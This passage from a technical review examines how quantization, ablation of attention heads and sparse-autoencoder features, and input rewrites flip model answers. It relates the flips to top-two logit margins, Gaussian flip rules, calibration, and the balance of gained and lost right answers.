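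The normal curve does not, however, help rank decisions within one model by their risk of flipping. Dividing every margin by the same σ leaves their order unchanged, so any formula that falls steadily as the margin grows ranks the decisions the same way. Counting flips on a sample of similar data predicted the overall flip rate better than the formula did. It therefore makes sense to estimate how many answers will change from a sample, and to use the margins to identify the answers most likely to change.

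### How well margins rank answers

A common measure of such a ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen changed answer had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking by margin gave 0.927 for the rounded reward models.

Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, found similar values in a different kind of network. Rane converted four image classifiers and one text classifier to 8-bit arithmetic, as developers do before putting a model on a phone, and compared 7,854 image decisions with those of the original networks. In one typical flip, the original network gave golden retriever a probability of 0.14 and cocker spaniel 0.12, and the converted network reversed the order. For DeiT tiny, a small transformer that classifies images,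 84% of the flips from one conversion were among the 10% of images with the smallest margins.

Changing a model's input, rather than its components, can also flip its answers. Hu and colleagues rewrote 500 exam questions in six ways meant to preserve the task, such as adding an irrelevant distraction. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the originals correctly but got 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions (8%) wrong. The margin on the original question alone scored 0.869 at predicting these changes.

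| Perturbation | Study | AUROC of the original margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding of reward models | Shewale and colleagues | 0.927 |
| 8-bit conversion of the image classifier ResNet 50 | Rane | 0.90 to 0.97 |
| 8-bit conversion of a sentiment classifier (three methods) | Rane | 0.98 |
| Rewritten exam questions, Qwen3-32B | Hu and colleagues | 0.869 |

Rewriting a question can change what the model attends to and how it processes the problem, so a somewhat lower score is unsurprising. But the tasks and models differ too much for the table to show that margins generally predict answer flips from weight changes better than those from input changes.

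Even when the AUROC is high, most answers with small margins may stay the same. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where a slight change to an image, such as a shift in exposure, changed a vision-language model's final answer. The gap between the top two probabilities was below 0.3 at 93.0% of the tokens where the new response departed from the old one, but at only 11.7% of the other tokens.

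This separation is less sharp than it looks, because there were 88,071 ordinary tokens and only 2,775 points of departure. Their figures imply that about 2,600 departures and 10,300 ordinary tokens had gaps below 0.3, so only one in five tokens below that threshold was a departure, compared with about one in 400 above it. A large margin is good evidence that a choice will survive, but a small margin is much weaker evidence that it will change. The Gaussian rule has the same asymmetry, since even an exact tie has only a 50% chance of flipping.

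Chance also affects which of the vulnerable answers change. Static 8-bit conversion uses a small sample of inputs to set the rounding levels. When Rane repeated one conversion of ResNet 50 with a different sample, the two converted networks disagreed on 3.4% of images, not much less than the 4.1% on which the first disagreed with the original. If both changed about 4% of decisions, only a little over half of the images changed by one were also changed by the other. Margins can identify the answers at risk, but which of those change depends heavily on details that margins don't measure, such as the choice of sample.

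### Evidence from removing components

Apart from the input changes, all these tests altered many weights at once. Of Felicio's nine kinds of perturbation, layer removal is the closest to an ablation. It also departed most from the common pattern, changing about 6% fewer decisions than the other kinds at the same KL divergence. That difference is small, but a whole layer does many things at once, and removing a single head with a specialized job might act less like random noise.

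Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, mean-ablated groups of attention heads in three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. One task used the same kind of two-name sentences as Gupta and colleagues. On this task, ablating five heads in OLMoE 1B-7B cut the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong names from 3.95 to 0.95, but accuracy changed by only 0.6 percentage points. In OLMo 1B, ablating a different group of five heads lowered the average logit difference by about 2 out of 5 on a task about years, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Ablating two groups of heads together in Pythia 1B lowered the logit difference on the names task from 4.00 to −0.47 and accuracy from 90.4% to 37.6%.

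This is expected if an answer changes only once its lead is gone. But one name's lead over the other can differ from the margin between the top two words. On about 41% of the OLMoE prompts, some other word ranked above both names before any ablation. For those prompts, the lead between the names is a poor guide to whether the top choice will change. Accuracy can also stay the same when as many answers become correct as become wrong.

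Xu's single-head results show why an average lead is not enough. The task here gives two people's cities and then asks for one of them again, as in "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". The table gives the results for the five heads that attended most selectively to the right city in each model:

| Model | Average lead of the right city (logits) | Change in accuracy from removing one head (points) |
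|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.39 | +13 to +23 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 1.15 | −3 to +1.2 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.54 | −17 to +13 |

The model with the smallest lead changed its answers easily, consistent with the margin rule. But OLMo reacted far more strongly than OLMoE despite its larger lead. Each head has its own typical margin shift, so a σ measured for one head in one model does not apply to another.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed features, which are smaller parts than heads. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, produces features by splitting an activation vector into many candidate concepts. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly and had it judge statements true or false. Removing 16 of 16,384 features at one layer changed 8.1% of the answers, but the rate ranged from 24% for statements about translations to zero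 for statements about animal classes and for negated statements about inventors. The researchers consider the zeros consistent with large margins in those two categories.

That guess is reasonable, but it doesn't test the rule. Each category had only 70 statements, and zero changes out of 70 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The removed features may also have been less active on those statements, which would have made the shifts small regardless of the margins.

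The averages above cannot show whether the answers with the smallest margins were the ones that changed. Applying the Gaussian rule to a single head also extrapolates from changes to many weights, so it is safest to check the rule on a sample for that head. A direct test would remove one head or layer at a time, group the questions by their original top-two margin m, and compare the share of changed answers in each group with Φ(−m/σ), using a σ measured for that component.

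### Shifts that favour one side

The assumption of symmetry is the most likely to fail when someone removes a component with a specific function. In one experiment on 800 statements, Tiwari and colleagues found that ablating the 16 features changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. Part of this imbalance arises because the model originally answered True on 710 statements and False on 90, but the rates also differ. About 12% of the True answers changed, compared with 4% of the False answers. The removed features supported the answer True, so removing them pushed the margins towards False.

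The Gaussian rule can accommodate this. If the perturbation moves margins towards the rival by b on average, the chance of a change becomes

Φ((b − m) / σ).

With σ = 0.5 and b = 0.5, an answer with a margin of 1 has a 16% chance of changing if the push works against it, compared with 2% if there is no push and about 0.1% if the push favours it. The same trial run provides both σ and b, but one has to compute b separately for True and False answers. A push towards False widens the margins of False answers and narrows those of True answers, so averaging over both would hide the effect.

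Removing more features can change fewer answers. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126. Removing the last 30 features moved the margin the other way and undid much of the earlier effect. The model gave clear True or False answers throughout, so a general breakdown does not explain the fall. A forecast that scales σ up with the number of removed parts would have predicted more changes at 126 features than at 96. It is safer to measure the shift for the exact set to be removed.

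### Shifts too large or too uneven for the rule

The rule also fails for very strong perturbations, because Φ(−m/σ) can never exceed 50%. It assumes a single rival token and a shift that is equally likely to help or hurt. When Felicio stored weights with only 2 bits, between 94% and 100% of next-token choices changed. The altered model was choosing among tens of thousands of tokens, and its choices had little relation to the original ones. Total variation still predicted the flip rate fairly well, with 0.75 to 0.98 times the usual number of flips per unit, but the square-root relation with KL divergence no longer held.

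Margins also rank answers poorly in this regime. Rane had registered the prediction that margins would reach an AUROC of at least 0.85 for every standard 8-bit conversion of the image classifiers. The prediction failed for the two networks designed for mobile devices, where AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.92. One conversion changed 98% of EfficientNet B0's decisions, which must include confident ones, and lowered its accuracy by 84 points. These failures are easy to notice because every conversion of the two mobile networks also lowered accuracy by more than 2 points. Rane concludes that the margin describes the effects of well-behaved conversions but not broken ones.

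Shewale and colleagues found a failure in judge models that is harder to spot. A judge is an ordinary language model that reads two responses and states which is better. Its margin is the difference between the logits of the verdicts "A" and "B". The rule always predicted too many flips for the scalar reward models, but it predicted too few for the judges in two of six settings. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B changed 37.6% of its verdicts, while the rule predicted 23.6%.

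The extra flips came from verdicts with margins of 3 to 5σ. If margin shifts followed a normal distribution, the chance of a flip would be about 1 in 740 at 3σ and less than 1 in 3 million at 5σ. The judges' margin shifts must therefore include more very large values than a normal distribution would, or depend on the verdict in a way that a single σ does not capture. Ordinary multiple-choice answers, like the judges' verdicts, come from token logits rather than a dedicated score, so the reward-model results may not be a good basis for treating a margin of 4σ as safe in ablations.

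### Dividing the margin by sensitivity

A single σ treats all answers with the same margin alike, although some are more easily moved than others. For changes to the final vector, the correction is exact. Each option i has a row of output weights wᵢ, and the distance from the vector to the point where options i and j tie is

distance = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖,

where the denominator is the length of the difference between the two rows. An answer with a margin of 3 and a denominator of 6 is 0.5 from a tie. An answer with a margin of only 2 and a denominator of 2 is 1.0 away, so it is safer despite its smaller margin. If a perturbation adds random noise of strength s in every direction, σ for that pair of options is s × ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, and the distance divided by s is the m/σ of the Gaussian rule.

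Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, use this formula to explain when the margin alone is enough. If the denominators are about equal for all pairs of options, ranking by margin gives the same order as ranking by distance. They studied image classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes (tiny alterations to an image designed to cause an error) and estimated the smallest alteration that would change each decision. In most models, which they call margin-consistent, the logit margin tracked the size of this alteration well, with correlations of up to 0.86. For the two exceptions, they trained a small predictor on the final vector, and its output tracked the size of the alteration more closely than the margin did.

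Sensitivity is much harder to estimate for perturbations that start earlier in the network. One method is to compute the gradient, the rate at which the margin changes as an internal activation starts to move, and assume that this rate holds for the whole change. Hu and colleagues did this at the middle layer of Qwen3-32B and divided the predicted fall in the margin by the margin itself. This ratio scored an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the margin alone. The predicted fall almost never exceeded the margin, even for answers that did change. A rate measured at one point is evidently a poor predictor of the effect of a large change that passes through dozens of further layers.

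*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (Du and Ma, 2026) describes a related problem in models that generate text as continuous vectors before turning them into tokens. Dividing the margin by an estimate of local sensitivity gives a radius within which a token should not change. Du and Ma found tokens that did change within this radius, and they treat it as a diagnostic, not a guarantee.

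The size of an internal change is not enough to predict whether the answer will change. Jung and colleagues found that image changes moved the model's activations by nearly the same average distance whether they flipped the answer (15.2) or not (15.6), but in different directions. Tiwari and colleagues found that a smaller change could even alter more answers. Removing a set of 16 features that made up 13.9% of the activation vector's length changed about 6% of answers, while removing another 16 that made up only 5.7% of the length changed 12%.

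Measuring the perturbation's effect partway through the network improved on the margin's predictions. Hu and colleagues supplemented the margin with how far the rewrite moved the middle layer's activations and how much that distance grew by the final layer, which raised the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.907. They reached 0.953 with measurements between layers 52 and 54 of the model's 64, but they had picked those layers using the same set of questions. Predicting this late saves little computation, since by layer 54 the model has already done most of what it takes to produce the new answer.

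## Predicting whether a change gains or loses a right answer

A small top-two margin makes an answer likely to change, but the change may be for better or worse. In many experiments, the model gains nearly as many right answers as it loses, although there are two reasons to expect more losses. A capable model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Also, every option that could replace a right answer is wrong, and so are most of the options that could replace a wrong one.

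### Where the idea of flips comes from

Dutta and colleagues described this pattern in 2024, when they compared language models before and after compression. They introduced "flips", a measure of the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and argued that developers should report it alongside accuracy. They mainly tested chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using six rounding schemes. They also pruned weights and removed the last layers of Llama 2 13B. As they removed more layers, flips on MMLU rose almost linearly, even while accuracy had hardly changed.

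Their explanation is that wrong answers have smaller margins on average, so more of them change, and that when they change, the new answer is right somewhat more often than chance. The table gives their MMLU results for one 4-bit method. The margins are differences in probability, not logits, and the last three columns are calculated from the published accuracies and rates of change.

| Model | Average margin, right / wrong answers | Share changed, right / wrong answers | Losses per 100 questions | Gains per 100 questions | Changed wrong answers that became right |
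|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.72 / 0.49 | 12.8% / 19.9% | 6.1 | 4.6 | 43% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.72 / 0.44 | 8.7% / 16.9% | 4.7 | 3.4 | 43% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.76 / 0.43 | 5.0% / 13.2% | 3.2 | 2.4 | 50% |
| Yi 6B | 0.72 / 0.36 | 10.3% / 23.9% | 6.5 | 4.4 | 50% |
| Yi 34B | 0.82 / 0.47 | 6.0% / 19.4% | 4.5 | 2.9 | 60% |

The results support both parts of the explanation. Wrong answers changed 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as right ones, and well over a third of the wrong answers that changed became right. But gains offset less of the losses than the paper's summary suggests. Losses exceeded gains by a third to a half in every row, and accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.1 points. Gains and losses were closer with gentler methods. When GPTQ, another 4-bit method, rounded the weights of Llama 2 13B, the model lost 3.3 right answers per 100 questions and gained 3.2.

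The average margins are weaker evidence than the rates of change. The number of flips depends on how many answers are close to a tie, and we can't work that out from an average of 0.43. The margins also can't be compared across tests. On HellaSwag, where the options are whole sentence endings and the scoring is different, Llama 2 70B had average margins of only 0.11 and 0.04, but 2.8% of its answers flipped, compared with 5.7% on MMLU.

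### A thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, and a perturbation changes 28 of the right answers (4%) and 60 of the wrong ones (20%). If 45% of those 60 become right, the model gains 27 right answers, and the other 33 change from one wrong option to another. The score falls from 700 to 699, although 88 answers have changed. Dutta and colleagues count only the 28 losses and 27 gains as flips, which gives a flip rate of 5.5%.

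Varying the assumptions shows which of them matters most:

| Assumption | Losses | Wrong answers changed | Gains | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 28 | 60 | 27 | 69.9% |
| Changed wrong answers land at random | 28 | 60 | 20 | 69.2% |
| Wrong answers change as rarely as right ones (4%) | 28 | 12 | 5 | 67.7% |

Most of the effect comes from wrong answers changing more often than right ones, and a smaller part comes from wrong answers landing on the right option more often than chance when they change.

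Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write this bookkeeping as a formula:

new score = old score + volume × (2f − 1) / N,

where N is the number of questions, the volume is gains plus losses, and f is the share of the volume that are gains. In the example, the volume is 55 and f is 27/55, or about 0.49, so the score changes by −0.001. The formula is true by definition, but it separates how many answers change from whether the changes help.

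They applied it to 28 compressed copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, on tests that included programming, mathematics and following instructions. Among the copies closest to the original (17 for Qwen and 16 for Devstral), KL divergence's rank correlation with the volume was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlation with the score was 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. The lack of a significant correlation with the score is partly a result of how they chose the group, because they drew its boundary to make that correlation non-significant. They did not select for the correlation with volume, which shows that the divergence still varied enough within the group to predict volume.

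A test on individual programming problems supports this. Nikolić and colleagues took problems that only one of two compressed copies solved and checked whether that copy had the lower divergence on the problem. In five pairings, it did in only 42% to 49% of cases, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The divergence thus indicates how many answers will change but is of little use for predicting whether the changes will help.

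### Why near ties cost so little accuracy

The two-part explanation shows how gains and losses can match, but not why they nearly match in so many different models. Calibration may be part of the reason. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that options it gives a 45% probability are right 45% of the time.

Suppose a calibrated model gives its leading option 45% and the runner-up 43%. Over 100 such questions, the leader is right on about 45 and the runner-up on about 43. If a perturbation swaps the two on all of them, the model loses about 45 right answers and gains about 43. The average net loss per swap is the gap between the two probabilities, here 0.02 right answers. The model's overall accuracy doesn't affect this average, because only the swapped answers change.

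Small perturbations mostly swap options that were nearly tied, so they lower accuracy only slightly. Stronger perturbations also overturn answers that had a large lead. For example, 100 swaps from an option with 80% probability to one with 10% would lose 80 right answers and gain 10. Losses should therefore outnumber gains as perturbations get stronger.

This argument holds only if the model is calibrated and the perturbation is blind, meaning that once the original probabilities are known, whether it swaps two options is unrelated to which one is right. Under these assumptions, a perturbation can raise accuracy by luck on a particular set of questions but never on average, because the new answer always had a lower original probability than the old one. A perturbation that reliably raises accuracy must break one of the assumptions, for example by removing something that pushed the model towards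 wrong answers.

The results on school mathematics problems in Dutta and colleagues' paper are consistent with this. The model writes out a solution to these problems, so a wrong answer that changes isn't limited to a short list of options. Llama 2 70B chat still gained about 9.6 right answers per 100 problems at 4 bits and lost 8.7. But with the same method, the accuracy of Cohere's Command R+ fell from 69.5% to 50.3%, with about 25 losses and 6 gains per 100 problems.

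Nikolić and colleagues also found that gains made up a smaller share of flips as divergence grew, though the strength of this relationship varied by test. Across all the Qwen copies, the rank correlation between divergence and the share of gains was −0.59 on one programming test and −0.18 on an instruction-following test.

### What the 2026 experiments add

*Sirius-Tiamat* tests Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that chooses among named options in a single pass. On average across a range of compression methods, 1.73% of its right answers and 11.46% of its wrong answers changed. Wrong answers changed 6.6 times as often, a higher ratio than for any of the Llama 2 or Yi models above.

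The same study tested Laya on 800 public exam questions that were very different from its training data, and it answered only 37% correctly. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 171 answers, losing 52 right answers and gaining 48. Deleting the top eight of its 28 layers changed 194 answers, losing 53 right answers and gaining 57. In both cases, about 40% of the originally wrong answers that changed became right.

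The main reason gains kept pace with losses was different here. Laya started with many more wrong answers than right ones. Its margins were small on nearly every question, with a median of 0.7, so its right answers were not much less likely to change than its wrong ones. About 18% of right answers changed in each experiment, compared with 24% of wrong answers after rounding and 28% after deleting layers. The deletion result also shows that gains and losses can stay balanced when components are removed, although deleting eight layers is very different from removing a single attention head.

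When there are only two options, a wrong answer that changes always becomes right. Shewale and colleagues rounded a Qwen2.5-7B judge to 4 bits and found that 6.37% of its verdicts changed, 94 from right to wrong and 96 from wrong to right. The calibration argument predicts this nearly even split if the changed verdicts were close to ties.

*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) gives more direct evidence that rounding acts like symmetric noise. It covers LLaDA and Dream, two language models that fill in several tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Among choices with a margin below 0.1, rounding weights and activations to 4 bits changed 47% of LLaDA's and 51% of Dream's. If the rounding error usually favoured the leading token, or usually favoured its rival, these figures would be well away from 50%. But a push towards one particular token could still go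 unnoticed, because that token leads in some places and trails in others.

When a change turns a right answer wrong, the original margin was usually small. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which altered French questions instead of the model, sorted the originally right answers into four equal groups by margin. For three Qwen3 models, 83% to 96% of the losses came from the group with the smallest margins. For another model, only 63% to 73% did.

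### Shifts that favour one answer

Everything changes if a perturbation pushes towards the same answer on every question. To detect this, the margin has to compare two fixed answers, such as Yes minus No, so that a positive value always means Yes. Suppose the perturbation turns an old margin m into

new margin = a × m + b,

where a stretches or shrinks all margins and b is a constant push. The new margin is zero when m = −b/a, so that is where the boundary between Yes and No now lies on the old scale.

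With a = 0.5 and b = −1, the boundary moves from 0 to 2. An old margin of 1.5 becomes −0.25, so the answer changes from Yes to No. An old margin of −1.5 becomes −1.75, so the answer stays No. Every answer with an old margin between 0 and 2 changes from Yes to No, and none changes the other way. If b is zero, the boundary stays at zero for any positive a, so the model may become much less confident without changing any answers.

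Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, found shifts close to this form in models that answer questions about images. They added an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each question and introduced it as a caption possibly related to the image. This changes the input rather than a component, but the mathematics of the boundary is the same.

One of their tests asks whether a named object appears in a picture. When the sentence came after the question, the fitted line for LLaVA-1.5-7B had a slope of 0.55 and an offset of −1.05, so a Yes needed an original margin of about 1.9 to survive. About 16.5% of answers changed. When the sentence came before the question, the slope was 0.73 but the offset only −0.04, and 3.7% changed. Margins shrank in both cases, but many answers changed only where there was also a push. (The paper's main results give a flip rate of just 2.3% for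 this model and test, so the contrast between the two placements is more informative than either rate.)

Wang and colleagues undid much of the shift with two fitted numbers, a and b. They estimated both on some questions, then subtracted b from the new margins of other questions and divided by a. This raised accuracy on the object test from 78.0% to 84.6%, close to the original 86.1%, and cut the share of changed answers from 16.6% to 6.1%. Random noise can't be corrected this way, because its direction on one question doesn't predict its direction on the next.

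Their most one-sided result came from Qwen2-VL-7B on MME, a broad test on which half the right answers are Yes. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 60.1%, and 42.0% of answers changed. With only two possible answers, that means about 35 losses and 7 gains per 100 questions. Nearly all the changes were from Yes to No. Before the shift, the model had wrongly answered Yes about 8 times per 100 questions, and about 7 of those answers became right because it answered Yes far less often, with no improvement in image recognition.

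Whether a one-sided shift helps or hurts accuracy therefore depends on the answer key. In AMBER, another of the tests, 66% of the right answers are No. Adding the unrelated sentence without calling it a caption raised InternVL3's overall accuracy from 88.3% to 88.8%, but lowered its accuracy on questions whose right answer was Yes from 85.7% to 81.0%.

### Removing a component that always favours one option

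A head like the one in the earlier ablation example adds 2.0 to the logit of A on every question. Mean ablation would preserve this addition, but zeroing the head removes it. If the outputs of later layers do not change, zeroing lowers A's margin over every other option by 2.0, so a is 1 and b is −2. Every answer of A with a lead below 2 then changes to another option, while answers of B, C and D stay the same.

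Suppose 100 answers of A have leads below 2, so removing the head changes all of them. If 30 were right, the model loses those 30. If 40 of the other 70 move to the right option, it gains 10 right answers overall. But if 60 were right and 25 of the other 40 move to the right option, it loses 35 overall. The head's effect on the logits is the same in both cases. That effect is enough to predict that answers will move away from A, but predicting the change in accuracy also requires knowing how often these low-margin answers are right. A gain is more likely if the model chooses A too often.

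The 16 features that Tiwari and colleagues removed, which supported the answer True, appear to have worked in a similar way.

A negative offset can also arise without such a push. *Sirius-Tiamat* fits the same kind of line to Laya's margins, but defines the margin as the original leader's lead over its strongest rival, whichever options those are. With a quarter of the attention heads in each layer removed, the slope was 0.65 and the offset −1.61. Symmetric noise alone can produce a negative offset on this measure, because when there are several rivals, the strongest one after the change is often one whose score the noise raised.

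The same fits show that shrinking the margins matters little unless they also shift in one direction. Deleting eight layers reduced the slope to 0.11, so differences between margins shrank to about a ninth, but only 2.4% of decisions changed on the synthetic test questions. The fitted line predicted 11.6%, so it was a poor guide to flips after layer deletion. Measuring the shift between fixed pairs of options, such as A and B, and counting the changes in each direction is a better way to find out whether removing a component favours a particular option.

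## Interventions that have corrected wrong answers

Engineers make most of the changes described so far to save memory or computation, and any corrected answers are a side effect. Some researchers have instead removed or rearranged parts of a trained model to correct wrong answers. Several of them report large gains, but most report only accuracy, which does not show how far the right answer trailed the model's wrong answer before the change.

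### Why removing a part can help

Each logit is a sum of contributions, so the right answer's lead over a wrong one is also a sum. Suppose four components contribute 1.5, 0.8, −0.4 and −2.2 to that lead. The total is −0.3, so the model answers wrongly. If the other contributions stay the same, removing the third component raises the lead to 0.1 and removing the fourth raises it to 1.9, so either removal corrects the answer. But the fourth component may contribute +1.0 on another question, where removing it could make a right answer wrong.

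Such contributions can survive training when a component helps more often than it hurts. Training can also leave behind connections that never help. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found one in a one-layer, 2.9-million-parameter transformer they had trained. Each logit in this model splits into three parts, one directly from the current token, one from attention and one from the MLP block. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the correct next token is "E", but none of the three parts ranks it first. The direct part scores " Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest and the MLP block scores "ATION" highest. "E" is the only token that scores fairly well in all three.

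The last token of "ACETYLCHOLIN" is "IN", and the strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection can only make predictions worse. The likely cause is superposition. The model has 4,096 tokens but its vectors have only 256 dimensions, so a useful connection from "IN" to one token creates unwanted connections to others. Turner and colleagues call a connection that is harmful or has no real effect an interference weight.

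To see how common these are, they rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections and estimated how removing one changes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the actual next token. In a random sample, 48% of the connections lowered the loss on average and 13% had no effect, leaving about 39% that raised it, although many of those effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

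The harmful connections were also weak. In every part of the model, the strongest helpful connection affected the output at least ten times as much as any harmful one. Removing the weakest 70% of all connections at once raised the loss by only 0.01, which is like lowering the right token's probability by 1%. Interference of this kind could change an answer when the margin is small but would rarely do so when it is large. The experiment measured loss, not corrected answers or their margins, and an attention head in a large model combines many such connections, so its harmful effect on a particular question could be much bigger.

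### Simplifying one weight matrix

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) made an early attempt to exploit this with LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), introduced in *The Truth is in There*. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of very simple matrices, ordered from largest to smallest. LASER keeps the largest and discards the rest, usually in one MLP matrix in a later layer. For each model and test, Sharma and colleagues tried many layers and amounts of reduction on 20% of the questions, then evaluated the best setting on the other 80%.

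Across three models and eight tests, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 cases, stayed the same in one and fell by 0.1 points in another. The table shows some of the largest and smallest changes:

| Model | Test | Accuracy before / after | Loss before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | facts about named people and things (CounterFact) | 13.1% / 24.0% | 5.78 / 5.05 |
| Llama 2 7B | the same | 35.6% / 37.6% | 3.61 / 3.49 |
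| Llama 2 7B | reasoning about beliefs | 44.8% / 63.4% | 0.78 / 0.73 |
| GPT-J 6B | gender of the person in a biography | 70.9% / 97.5% | 3.86 / 4.20 |
| GPT-J 6B | multi-step questions (HotPotQA) | 19.6% / 19.5% | 3.40 / 3.39 |

On CounterFact, Sharma and colleagues report that the set of right answers only grew as they discarded more of the matrix. That would mean almost no right answers became wrong, whereas rounding spoils about as many answers as it corrects. Before the change, GPT-J's wrong answers were often common words such as "the" or "of", and afterwards it named the right person, place or language. The corrected facts tended to be rare in the training data. When they ran the model with only the discarded part of the matrix, it produced common words or wrong answers of the right type, which supports their view that the discarded part had been interfering with weakly learned facts.

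The gender result is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose by 27 points, but the loss got worse. A loss of 4.20 corresponds to a typical probability of 1.5% for the right word, so the test apparently compares words that the model was unlikely to produce. A constant bias towards one gender could also explain many of the original errors, and removing it would raise accuracy without the model making better use of the biographies. Measuring accuracy separately for each gender would show whether this happened.

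Along with these gains, GPT-J became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose from 4.8 to as much as 5.0. Sharma and colleagues evaluate the change by accuracy and loss, which don't show the margins of the corrected answers. Accuracy is the same whether the right answer's logit is just below that of "the" or far below it.

### Removing a head that carries an error

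Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, looked for single attention heads responsible for mistakes in long solutions. Their tasks repeat one simple step many times. In one task, 50 people in turn either flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model has to track which side is up. Of the errors that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made on this task, 78.6% came from writing the wrong person's name at some step. A failed long solution can therefore often be traced to a single wrong token, which researchers can study by ablation.

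They zeroed each head in turn at every token position and recorded the probability of the right token. On ten sampled errors, removing any one of four heads raised that probability by about 0.6 on average. For a single question, a rise of 0.6 requires a shift of at least 2.8 in the right token's log-odds, so these removals changed the scores substantially. Three of the four heads are in the first layer. Other heads in that layer are indispensable, and removing one brought the probability of the model's original prediction close to zero, whether that prediction was right or wrong.

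The earlier test used only ten errors, which were also used to select the heads, so Li and colleagues repeated it on 100 other wrong predictions and 300 right ones from each of two tasks. They report that removing one head corrected many of the errors and preserved the right predictions, but they show this as probability distributions and do not count how many predictions became right or wrong.

Their explanation is that the model computes the right and wrong tokens side by side. Heads in later layers, which write the answer into the residual stream, carried both. When the model's prediction was wrong, the wrong token ranked between second and third on average in the output of two of these heads, and the right token ranked between fourth and fifth. Removing an error-carrying head from an early layer weakened the wrong token in these two heads' output and strengthened the right one.

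One method corrects errors while the model is writing by removing heads. It intervenes when a token's entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, exceeds 0.3. A small language model trained on past errors then picks three heads from a list of eight to ten. The method removes each head separately and takes a majority vote among the three resulting tokens.

The table gives average accuracy over seven tasks. In the last column, the method intervened exactly where the errors were, which requires knowing the right solution in advance.

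| Model | Unchanged | Intervening at high entropy | Intervening at known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

The usable version raised accuracy in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It also helped in most tests on the two tasks that were not used to train the head selector. Each task had only about 100 questions, so the 1.6-point gain for Qwen3-8B could easily be noise, but the consistent gains across the other three models are less likely to be.

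Li and colleagues report entropies instead of margins. If two tokens share all the probability, an entropy of 0.3 means that the leading token has about 91%, which is a margin of 2.3. The usable version therefore intervenes mostly where the lead is fairly small. Qwen2.5-7B's wrong tokens had average entropies between 0.07 and 0.24, depending on the task, so the method probably never acts on many of them. That would help explain why accuracy is so much higher when the error positions are known. The low entropies also hint that some corrected tokens had been well ahead, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this, because an average of 0.1 could also arise if one error in seven were an exact tie and the model were nearly certain of the rest.

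In one control, they removed heads chosen at random from the list. This worked less well than using the trained selector, so the choice of head matters. In the other, they deleted the model's first choice and sampled again from what was left. This barely helped on the coin task and substantially hurt performance on multiplication and a programming task.

The second control always replaces the token, even when the detector has stopped at a correct one, whereas removing a head can leave a correct token in place. The control could therefore do poorly even if every error were a near tie with the correct token in second place. Running it only at known errors would be a fairer comparison.

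### Removing heads associated with right or wrong predictions

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, chose attention heads without tracing any particular error. They studied three StarCoder2 models, with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, as the models filled in gaps in Java code. For each head, they grouped similar attention patterns, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They trained a classifier to predict from these groups whether the language model's next token was right. The classifier was 55% to 70% accurate, depending on the task.

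Katzy and colleagues then scored each head using SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's prediction among its inputs. A positive score means that the head's pattern moved the classifier towards "right", and a negative score means towards "wrong". They zeroed growing sets of heads with extreme scores, up to 800 where enough were available, and tested each set on 1,000 predictions that had been right and 1,000 that had been wrong.

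Removing a few of these heads improved accuracy. When predicting the end of a line, the 15B model gained up to 271 more right predictions than it lost. When filling in text strings, the best net gain was 112, for the 3B model. Removing more heads caused a sudden collapse, in which all 1,000 right predictions became wrong and no wrong ones became right. On text strings, the 3B model, which has 720 heads, collapsed after losing the 200 with the most positive scores or the 100 with the most negative. As controls, removing equal numbers of random heads or of heads with scores near zero reduced accuracy gradually.

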